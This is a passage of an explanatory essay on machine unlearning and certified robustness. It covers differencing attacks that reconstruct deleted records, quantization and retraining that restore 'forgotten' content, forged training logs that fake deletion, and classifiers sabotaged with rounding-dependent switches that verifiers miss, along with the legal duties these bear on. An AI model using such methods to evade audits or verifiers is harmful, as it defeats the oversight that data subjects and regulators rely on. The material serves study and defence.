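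Researchers call this a differencing attack, and it works on models too. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers queried a model before and after unlearning. Comparing the responses made it easier to tell whose data the model had contained, and some attackers reconstructed the deleted records with high confidence.

In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) would let Alice take this risk if she understands it. They worry more about the people whose data remains. Suppose five employees earn €30,000, €40,000, €50,000, €60,000 and €70,000, and the company publishes the median, €50,000. Alice, who earns the most, then has her salary erased. If the company takes the lower of the two middle salaries as the new median, it publishes €40,000, which reveals another colleague's salary to her.

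This example is open to the objection that an exact median always reveals somebody's salary, with or without deletions. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about a task that is safe to perform once. They show that there is a task with two properties:

- An algorithm can perform it once, accurately and with differential privacy, and both ε and δ approach zero as the dataset grows.
- If the algorithm has to keep performing the task accurately on the remaining data, an attacker who controls a few entries and deletes them in stages can reconstruct almost all the other entries. "A few" means a number that grows with the dataset, but it can grow as slowly as one likes.

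The task uses a dataset with ordinary records and blank entries. The number of blanks determines which batch of questions the algorithm must answer about the ordinary records. Each answer need only be an approximate count of the records with some property. One batch of noisy answers reveals little about the records. But the attacker owns the blanks, and each time it deletes some, the algorithm must answer the next batch. Eventually the attacker has answers to every question on a fixed list and can use them to reconstruct the dataset with a method known since 2008.

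The attack works only if the attacker sees the results after every stage and the answers stay accurate enough. The first property also relies on a larger δ than researchers normally accept. With a more conventional δ, the attacker must control more entries, and the number needed grows faster than log(1/δ)/ε². Cohen and colleagues also designed the task to make the attack possible. The theorem proves that perfect retraining does not rule out such a leak, but not that ordinary models leak in this way.

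A smaller leak appeared in a simulation of a more ordinary task, in which an algorithm sorts points on a line into two clusters and publishes the average of each. An attacker deletes some of their own points, which shifts the averages slightly. Occasionally this moves exactly one of somebody else's points to the other cluster, and the attacker can then calculate that point's value.

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects people whose records are not deleted. An algorithm is k-undeleted-safe if, for any sequence of up to k deletions, a simulator could convincingly imitate all the published results using only the first result and the values of the deleted records. Stricter versions let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the latest result. The salary total passes because anyone who knows the first total and Alice's salary can work out the second total, but the exact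 median fails because the colleague's €40,000 cannot be worked out from the first median and Alice's salary.

The definition does not require the algorithm to erase anything. A company that publishes a median once and ignores every later erasure request satisfies the definition. A controller would therefore need to pair this definition with one that covers erasure.

A developer could reply that Article 17 requires it to erase Alice's data, and that other parts of the GDPR protect everyone else. Publishing results less often also limits what they reveal about each person who leaves. If 20 people leave between two published salary totals, the difference shows only their combined pay, though someone who already knows what 19 of them earned could work out the last salary. Cohen and colleagues add that some existing unlearning methods can satisfy their definition, including methods that keep noisy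 totals and subtract the contribution of each person who leaves.

### When forgotten content comes back

Adjusting a finished language model takes less computation than retraining it, but many methods that do this come without a proof of deletion. Researchers test them by checking that the model no longer answers questions about the deleted material. A model can pass that check and still contain much of the material.

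One way to expose this is compression. Companies often shrink a model by storing each parameter with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantization. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on TOFU, a standard set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. The model had to forget 400 of these pairs. Of the seven methods in their main comparison, four reduced its accuracy on the forgotten questions to below 5%, and 4-bit compression then raised it again:

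| Unlearning method | Accuracy on forgotten questions | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The other three methods had not made the model forget in the first place.

Rounding may explain why compression can undo unlearning. Compressing a model to four bits rounds each parameter to the nearest of only 16 values. If two neighbouring values are 0.1 and 0.2, and unlearning has changed a parameter from 0.11 to 0.12, both round to 0.1. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that in its tests more than 99.9% of parameters had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. Eight bits allow 256 values, so small changes are more likely to survive. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tested a Llama 2 model and found that 8-bit results were generally closer than 4-bit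 results to those of the uncompressed model.

Khan and Sohel's result has limits. They simulated compression on an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of the model. When they merged the adapter into the model before compressing it to 4 bits, the forgotten answers did not return. They also describe 8-bit compression as harmless. But in their 8-bit results, accuracy on the forgotten questions dropped to zero for every method, even those that had forgotten almost nothing, so the simulation may have damaged the model's answers.

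Their own method kept accuracy on the forgotten questions at 4.4% after compression, but accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to remember fell to about 5%, compared with 52% under gradient ascent. Other researchers report better trade-offs. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose forgetting mostly persists after 4-bit and 8-bit compression, though it makes the model somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that little word-for-word text returned after 4-bit compression, but on a collection of news articles, the score for knowledge of the deleted material still rose from about 19 to 29.

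Further training can also bring content back. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama 2 models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly regained the deleted TOFU material when researchers trained them on it again. The paper's new method resisted this relearning better, but less well than full retraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and colleagues that training on a small amount of harmless, loosely related text can be enough to bring content back, without using the deleted material itself.

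These recoveries do not by themselves show that information remained after unlearning, because a model can also learn something for the first time. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models of knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Even a model retrained without certain facts recovered them after further training on other data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore treats recovery as evidence of leftover information only if it is consistently faster than in a model that never had the data and receives the same further training.

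*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearning methods with retraining for image models. When the researchers tried to restore the deleted knowledge, most of the methods they tested behaved quite differently from retraining, which suggests that these methods had hidden some of that knowledge.

Certified removal gives better protection here. If an unlearned model and a retrained one are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, applying the same compression or further training to both cannot make them easier to tell apart. Deleted content can therefore return only about as often as it would in the retrained model, within the (ε, δ) bound. Zhang and colleagues prove a related limit on how much deleted knowledge can be restored by small changes to a certified model's parameters. But as Bogen and colleagues note, nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for models that classify or predict,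 and they do not transfer easily to large language models.

Article 17 might allow some risk that unlearned data can be recovered, since regulators consider the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A company can control how anyone compresses or retrains its model if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it loses that control if it publishes the parameters, and compressing a model to 4 bits is routine. A company that compresses its own model before deployment has no excuse for testing only the uncompressed version, because its customers use the compressed one.

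### Can anyone check that the data has gone?

An inspector with full access to a model's parameters might still be unable to tell whether Alice's data had shaped them. During training, a computer repeatedly takes a small batch of records, works out how each would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Suppose a model has one parameter, and a batch contains Alice's record, which would raise it by 4, and Carol's, which would raise it by 2. The computer raises the parameter by the average, 3. Two other records that would raise it by 1 and 5 have the same average, so a training log could list them instead of Alice's and Carol's and still match the resulting parameter.

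Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this substitution forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, and show that it is possible, within a small error, for standard models and datasets. A dishonest company could leave its model unchanged, replace Alice's record with other people's throughout the training log, and present the log as proof that it had retrained without her.

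Since the same parameters can arise with or without Alice's data, Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the process that produced the parameters, not of the parameters themselves. Exact unlearning and certified removal fit this view reasonably well because both are properties of a procedure, but someone still has to verify that the company used that procedure.

Later work suggests that forging is harder in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing attacks cannot closely match the original changes, so a verifier can easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a randomly chosen record is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute. Neither result helps when two people supplied identical records.

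*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes that companies use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data involved. It also includes defences against two published forging methods. The approach comes closer to what Thudi and colleagues asked for because it provides evidence about the unlearning process, but it would not show that the company had deleted every other copy of the old model.

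Another kind of audit tests the unlearning procedure statistically. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), an auditor takes several batches of data and randomly chooses half of them. The auditor trains a model on the chosen batches along with other data, runs the procedure to unlearn them, and then guesses from the final model which batches were chosen. If the unlearning worked, the guesses should be little better than chance. After many runs, the auditor can calculate a minimum value for ε.

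This minimum was very small for methods with a proof but often exceeded 50 or 60 for methods without one. At ε = 50, an observer's odds could rise from even to about 5 × 10²¹ to 1, so the guarantee would be worthless. The audit can show that a company's claimed ε is too low, but a small minimum does not prove the claim, because a better test might find a higher one. The audit also requires repeated training runs, which a regulator might be able to arrange but Alice could not.

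Simpler tests can even reject genuine erasure. A common one measures how well someone can distinguish deleted records from records the model never saw. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and auditors often take it as a sign of forgetting. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) applied this test to two small language models they had retrained without the deleted records. On a collection of books, the models scored 0.122 and 0.257, so an auditor would have concluded that the deletion had failed. For at least one model, the problem seems to have been that the comparison books came from a different group than the deleted ones. Its score rose from 0.257 to 0.523 when Gulati and Wunder used comparison books from the same group.

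The test worked properly on a collection of scientific texts and was used there to judge three approximate unlearning methods on a Llama model. To pass, a method also had to affect mainly the deleted records and leave the model useful. None of the versions tried passed. Without these extra requirements, some models that unlearning had badly damaged passed the test.

Alice herself usually receives no evidence that her data was deleted. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) examined eleven methods and found none that forgot the data well, kept the model useful, protected against leaks and let people verify the deletion. A signal that lets people verify a deletion can also reveal whose data the company deleted. The paper proposes giving auditors internal access and hiding the signal from ordinary users.

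Article 17 of the GDPR does not give a person who requests erasure a right to inspect the model, and the regulation makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance. If erasure depends on the process the controller followed, the controller can document that process and let a regulator examine the code, the deletion records and the training run. This is more demanding than citing a theorem, but people already accept similar evidence when a firm certifies that it has shredded their files, even though they can't check for themselves.

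### Copies and derived models

Suppose the company gave its chatbot to others before Alice made her request. They may have trained it further, combined it with other models or passed it on. Graßhoff and colleagues call the results "models in the dark", because companies in the chain usually know only their immediate suppliers and customers. Someone using a shop's customer-support chatbot probably doesn't know which earlier models it came from. If the original model contained Alice's number, the shop's model may contain it too.

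The company's duties depend on how it shared the model. If customers only used it over the internet, the company has one model to update. If it gave copies to selected businesses, CNIL expects it to send them the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only that version. If it published the model, reaching everyone who has a copy becomes nearly impossible. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models, for example, more than a billion times.

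Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does. But the files are very large, and the developer would have little power to make people install the update. Replacing the original also doesn't change the models that others have already derived from it. For a certified guarantee to carry over to its derived model, a business would have to repeat its own training from the unlearned version, using data and choices that did not depend on Alice's data. Recipients would also hold both the old and the new version, which an attacker needs for differencing.

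The original developer may still have complied with the law. Its duties to notify others under Articles 17 and 19 have limits, and neither article makes it responsible for erasing data from everyone else's models. The other companies may have their own duties if their models contain Alice's personal data, and she can send each a separate request if she can find out who they are.

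## What does a robustness certificate prove?

A robustness certificate proves that a model gives the same answer for a particular input and for every other input within a stated distance of it. The certificate concerns a single model, whereas proofs about erasure compare a model trained with Alice's data to one trained without it. A developer might cite a robustness certificate when a law requires a system to be robust or safe. Most certificates concern image classifiers, where researchers first noticed the weakness that the proofs address.

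### Adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. In 2013 and 2014, two groups of researchers independently showed that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can change the classifier's answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker calculates which small adjustments most reduce the correct class's lead, applies them and repeats the calculation. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the answer.

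Developers can train a classifier on adversarial examples, which helps against known attacks. But *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A failed attack shows only that the classifier withstood that attack, whereas a certificate covers every change to an input up to a certain size, including changes from attacks not yet invented.

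The most common measure of a change's size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, written ℓ2. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Another measure, ℓ∞, is the largest single difference. The certified radius is the distance within which the answer cannot change.

### Propagating bounds through the network

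One way to get a certificate is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a network has one input, x = 0.5, which an attacker can change by up to 0.1, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Its score for "stop sign" is 2x, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Its score for "speed limit" is x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest score for "stop sign" is above the highest score for "speed limit", so the network will answer "stop sign" for every input the attacker can choose. In a real network, a program calculates the ranges for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches the scores.

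If the attacker can change x by 0.2, the range for 2x becomes 0.6 to 1.4 and the range for x becomes 0.3 to 0.7. These ranges overlap, so the method gives no certificate, even though 2x is larger than x for every positive x. This happens because the method treats the two scores as if they could vary separately. Methods of this kind may fail to certify a stable answer, but they should never certify an unstable one. More elaborate versions track how the values depend on each other. Exact methods certify every stable answer, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast on every large one.

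A quicker approach uses a single number for each layer, the most by which that layer can magnify a change. Multiplying these numbers gives a limit L for the whole network, known as a Lipschitz constant. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin m, no change with an ℓ2 size of up to

m / (L√2)

can alter the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show why a large lead means little without a small L. For one small photograph, an ordinary network's winning class led by 10.2, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to keep L at 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same picture.

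### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a sealed box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version that is now standard:

1. Take any classifier f and an image x, and choose a noise level σ (sigma).
2. Make many copies of x and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Run f on all the copies. The most common answer, class A, becomes the answer of a new "smoothed" classifier, g.
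4. From the counts, calculate p_A, a lower bound on the probability that f outputs A for a noisy copy. Also calculate p_B, an upper bound on the probability of any other class.
5. Calculate the radius:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into z. The theorem is that g outputs A for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than r.

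Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so

r = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it, and some copies cross into the region where f gives another answer. The worst possible f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. If 99% of the cloud is on A's side, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16. Moving the image that far puts half of the copies across the boundary, so A no longer has a majority. For every other f with the same 99%, the attacker must move the image at least as far. The proof needs no assumptions about how f works, so smoothing can be used with very large networks.

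The counts come from a sample, so the certificate can be wrong. In most of their experiments, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100 noisy copies to guess class A and another 100,000 to estimate p_A, and set p_B to 1 − p_A. This left at most a 0.1% chance that the radius was too large. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if f gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the estimate of p_A can be no higher than about 0.99993, so r can't exceed about 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

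The theorem is about g, so a company that certifies g and deploys f has a certificate for a classifier it does not use. It might do this because smoothing is slow. In 2019, certifying one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Classifying a picture with g using only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the two most common answers were too close. An attacker could make this happen much more often with a change slightly smaller than r.

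Noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Current systems reduce this problem by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before they classify the picture, an approach that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes and builds on. Accuracy still drops considerably. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) started with a classifier that was right on 88.6% of ImageNet pictures. After smoothing, its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 70%, 60% or 48%, depending on the setting.

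### How far is 1.16?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, called grey levels. Brightening the whole picture by one grey level adds 1/255 to every number, and few people would notice. The ℓ2 distance is

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52.

The brighter picture's distance is more than 1.16, so the certificate does not cover it. The classifier may well give the same answer for it, but the theorem does not guarantee that. The theorem does cover changing 100 of the numbers by 25 grey levels each, a distance of about 0.98, although someone would be more likely to notice those spots than the brightening. ℓ2 distance adds up changes across the whole picture, so a faint change everywhere can produce a larger distance than an obvious change in a small area.

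The brightening is only 1/255 when measured by ℓ∞, but a certificate for one distance gives much weaker protection under another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) show in *Position* that, for an image with d numbers, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. In the example, that is 1.16/388, or about three-quarters of a grey level.

An attacker does not have to respect either distance. A slight rotation changes many of a picture's pixel values, so certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that many robustness methods assume "narrow and artificial threat models", while disturbances in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

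### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose it outputs "cat" with probability 0.75 whatever picture it receives. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.75 and p_B = 0.25, the smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34. All the certificates are valid, but if only one picture in ten shows a cat, the smoothed classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

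An adversarial example can have a certificate too. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until f outputs "speed limit" for 99% of its noisy copies. The altered photograph has a certified radius of 1.16, within which g always outputs "speed limit". *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around an altered picture to measure how strong the attack was. Altered pictures may tend to have smaller radii because they lie close to a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees this.

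Researchers deal with wrong answers by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly with at least a given radius. This requires pictures that somebody has already labelled, so it doesn't help with a new photograph. Brau and colleagues, who work on certification, agree that a certificate establishes only stability, and say that no current approach comes close to certifying correctness.

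A user can still learn something from the certificate if there is a known limit on the attacker. Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 1.16, and an attacker could have changed the original by at most 1. The original then lies within the radius, so it would have received the same answer. If the attacker could have changed the original by 3, the certificate does not rule out a successful attack. The limit on the attacker is a world assumption in Jackson and Zave's sense, and the certificate provides no evidence for it.

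Cullen and colleagues also argue that publishing certificates can help attackers, who can narrow their search by skipping inputs within the certified radius, where no adversarial example exists. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### A stable answer when the right one has changed

Robustness certificates are based on the assumption that a small change to an input leaves the correct answer the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. They used an MNIST classifier that other researchers had certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and this radius allows every pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For 87% of the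 test digits, the classifier provably gave the labelled answer under any such change.

But a person with that much freedom can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 test digits automatically, using the most similar training picture of a different digit as a guide, and one of them altered 50 by hand in an image editor. They asked 40 people to label samples of the results. At least 70% of the people who saw a picture agreed on a new digit for 37 of the automatic pictures and for 88% of the handmade ones.

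The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the automatic pictures, much as its certificate would suggest. It matched people's labels on only 63% of those pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is "mathematically correct", but say it does not ensure 87% accuracy under attack, because people no longer see the same digit.

Making classifiers resist small changes seems to have made this problem worse. On the automatically generated pictures that people had relabelled, an ordinary classifier agreed with the people's labels 51% of the time, while five classifiers designed to resist small changes agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

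A smaller radius would avoid some of these errors, but it would also cover fewer harmless changes. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier certified at 19 would have to keep the same label after either change, and one with a smaller radius would have no guarantee for either. Certified radii for such photographs are currently around 1, so this conflict will matter more if they grow.

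Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a perfect distance is as hard as solving the original classification problem. Such a distance would always place pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things, so anyone who had one could classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

### Proofs and computer arithmetic

Proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the computer rounds the first sum back down to 16,777,216. In the 64-bit format the answer is 1. The 32-bit answer is also 1 if the computer subtracts before adding the 1.

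*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to construct adversarial images that contradicted the results of verifiers, the programs that check robustness guarantees. None of these images was within the certified radius of an actual test picture. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later found adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test pictures.

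In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like the one above in an MNIST classifier, so that rounding determined whether it behaved normally or gave wrong answers. One version was right on 98.11% of digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was right on 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time, but with one software library it was right on 0.11% when the processor handled them one at a time. Changing the batch size had changed the order of the additions.

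Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on sabotaged networks. All ten missed a switch that depended on precision, and six missed one that reacted to batch size. The result therefore matters most to a buyer who does not trust the supplier. The tests do not show whether rounding also invalidates certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined three ordinary image classifiers. The program that issued their certificates was itself formally verified and used exact arithmetic, so any failure had to come from rounding in the classifiers. Murray found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

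Murray then tampered with the classifiers by adding a number in the millions inside the network and cancelling it out in the last layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer the large number causes rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The altered MNIST classifier still classified 98.33% of digits correctly, down from 98.40%, but the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. For the other two classifiers, it refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of certificates.

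Murray's remedy is to increase the lead that the winning class must have, to allow for the worst possible rounding error. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and on most models it certified almost as many pictures as before. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) introduced an earlier verifier that also allowed for rounding, but in Murray's tests with 32-bit arithmetic it certified almost nothing on four of five models. Murray checked the new theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified code.

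Ordinary programming mistakes can cause larger errors than rounding in an honest network. Brau and colleagues report that flaws in one published certifier let a model receive certificates for 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also warn that a common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below. If the program stops too early, the estimate is too small, and because the certificate divides by L, the radius is too large.

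### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest accuracies among methods that control L on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves on earlier smoothing results on MNIST at larger radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the differences.

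| Pictures | Distance | Radius | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.25 | 92.0% | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.14 | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.42 | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 0.5 | 86.1% | *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 3.0 | 81.0% | *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* |
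| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.14 | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

In 2019, smoothing had already achieved better ImageNet results than Hu and colleagues later did, reaching 37% at a radius of 1.0. Its certificates, unlike theirs, carried a small chance of error. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each ImageNet radius, and the one for 1.0 classified only 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly.

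The ℓ1 results warrant some caution. The best earlier method in the same comparison fell from 69.8% at a radius of 0.5 to 29.2% at 3.0, while the new method hardly fell. The new method is fast because it uses a simplified, locally linear version of the network, so its figures are hard to compare with those from ordinary sampling.

These radii are small even for small pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so brightening the whole picture by one grey level changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.22. The 81.7% result does not cover that change, and the 55.8% result covers it but does not cover a change of two grey levels.

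### Certificates for language models

Large language models use a component called attention, which has no overall limit on how much it can magnify a change in its input. Researchers have built substitutes with a limit, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a model of this type at radii comparable to those certified for older image networks.

Text also needs a different measure of distance, because nobody can change a word by 0.1. Brau and colleagues describe a method that counts edits to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a classifier reads. Its certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same if an attacker makes up to a certain number of edits. This could protect a spam filter against a few deliberate misspellings.

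The number of edits between two sentences reflects their difference in meaning no better than ℓ2 distance reflects the difference people see between two images. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with one edit, and a certificate that covers this edit would guarantee the same label for both sentences, which would be wrong for one of them. Rewording a request can leave its meaning unchanged but take twenty edits, which a small radius would not cover. The certificate also applies only to the label a classifier assigns, so it does not show that a chatbot's written answer to a reworded question will be true or harmless.

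### What a narrow guarantee rules out

Defenders of certification can reply that partial protection is better than none. Within its radius, a valid certificate rules out every attack, regardless of the attacker's skill or computing power. Testing every nearby picture could not establish this, because a picture with 150,528 numbers has far too many neighbours. The earlier defences that stronger attacks broke had no such guarantee, even for the smallest change.

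Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete. They worry that people will hear the word "guarantee", assume they are safe and neglect other precautions, so that certificates become "security theater". This objection concerns how people present certificates, and developers can largely address it by stating the distance measure, the radius, the certified accuracy, the chance of error and the arithmetic that the proof assumes. A buyer who reads "37% of ImageNet test pictures, ℓ2 radius 1.0" is unlikely to mistake it for a promise that the system is secure.

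## Does certified robustness meet a demand for safety?

A hospital that buys a certified classifier will want to know whether it is safe to use on patients, and a regulator will ask whether it complies with the law. The main European law on this is the AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. A robustness certificate is relevant mainly to one of the threats the Act lists, adversarial examples, and it covers only some of those.

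### What the AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise in the system or its surroundings, particularly from its interaction with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans can help achieve this. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must limit the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs.

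The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Article 15 names data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Where appropriate, the provider must prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. The article sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the article doesn't set a minimum.

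Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each hazard and overall. It must repeat this work throughout the system's life and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

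Before sale, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Certified accuracy could be one of those metrics. The provider might promise, for example, that the classifier will label 80% of test pictures correctly, each with a certified radius of at least 1.0. The provider would still have to explain why a classifier that passes this test poses an acceptable risk.

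These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system that is on the market before its date does not have to meet the duties unless its design changes significantly.

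### Late standards

The EU postponed the duties largely because the technical standards were late. Words like "appropriate" leave providers unsure what to do, so the EU asks its standards organisations to write detailed specifications, called harmonised standards. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but if they do, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standards cover, unless someone shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity").

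A harmonised standard could therefore give a robustness certificate legal weight. If the standard accepted a certified radius of 1.0 for a certain kind of X-ray classifier, a public process would have chosen the specification, and a provider with a valid proof could rely on that choice. Without such a standard, the provider has to justify the radius.

In late 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a general overview of ways to assess neural networks (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, *Lost in Vagueness*, 2025). It includes formal methods, with a note that their proofs rely on restrictive assumptions. A second part of the series, on formal methods, existed internationally, but the EU had not adopted it. A third, on adversarial attacks and changes in data, was still in preparation. The standards organisations had missed an April 2025 deadline and hoped to finish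 in early 2026, but the July 2026 regulation still gave late standards as a reason for delay.

The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on the standards being ready. Lawmakers dropped that condition, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so the duties will start whether or not the standards exist.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general standard will help much. The Commission's research centre has asked for a few requirements that apply to all kinds of AI and are clear enough to follow in a particular case. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. They would add standards for each field, such as medical imaging, and a shared collection of methods that providers could update.

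Two other routes are further along, but neither gives a robustness proof special status. A provider that satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers the same requirements. For risk management, the German engineering association VDE describes a standard, EN 18228, that ranks safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last.

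### What "robustness" covers

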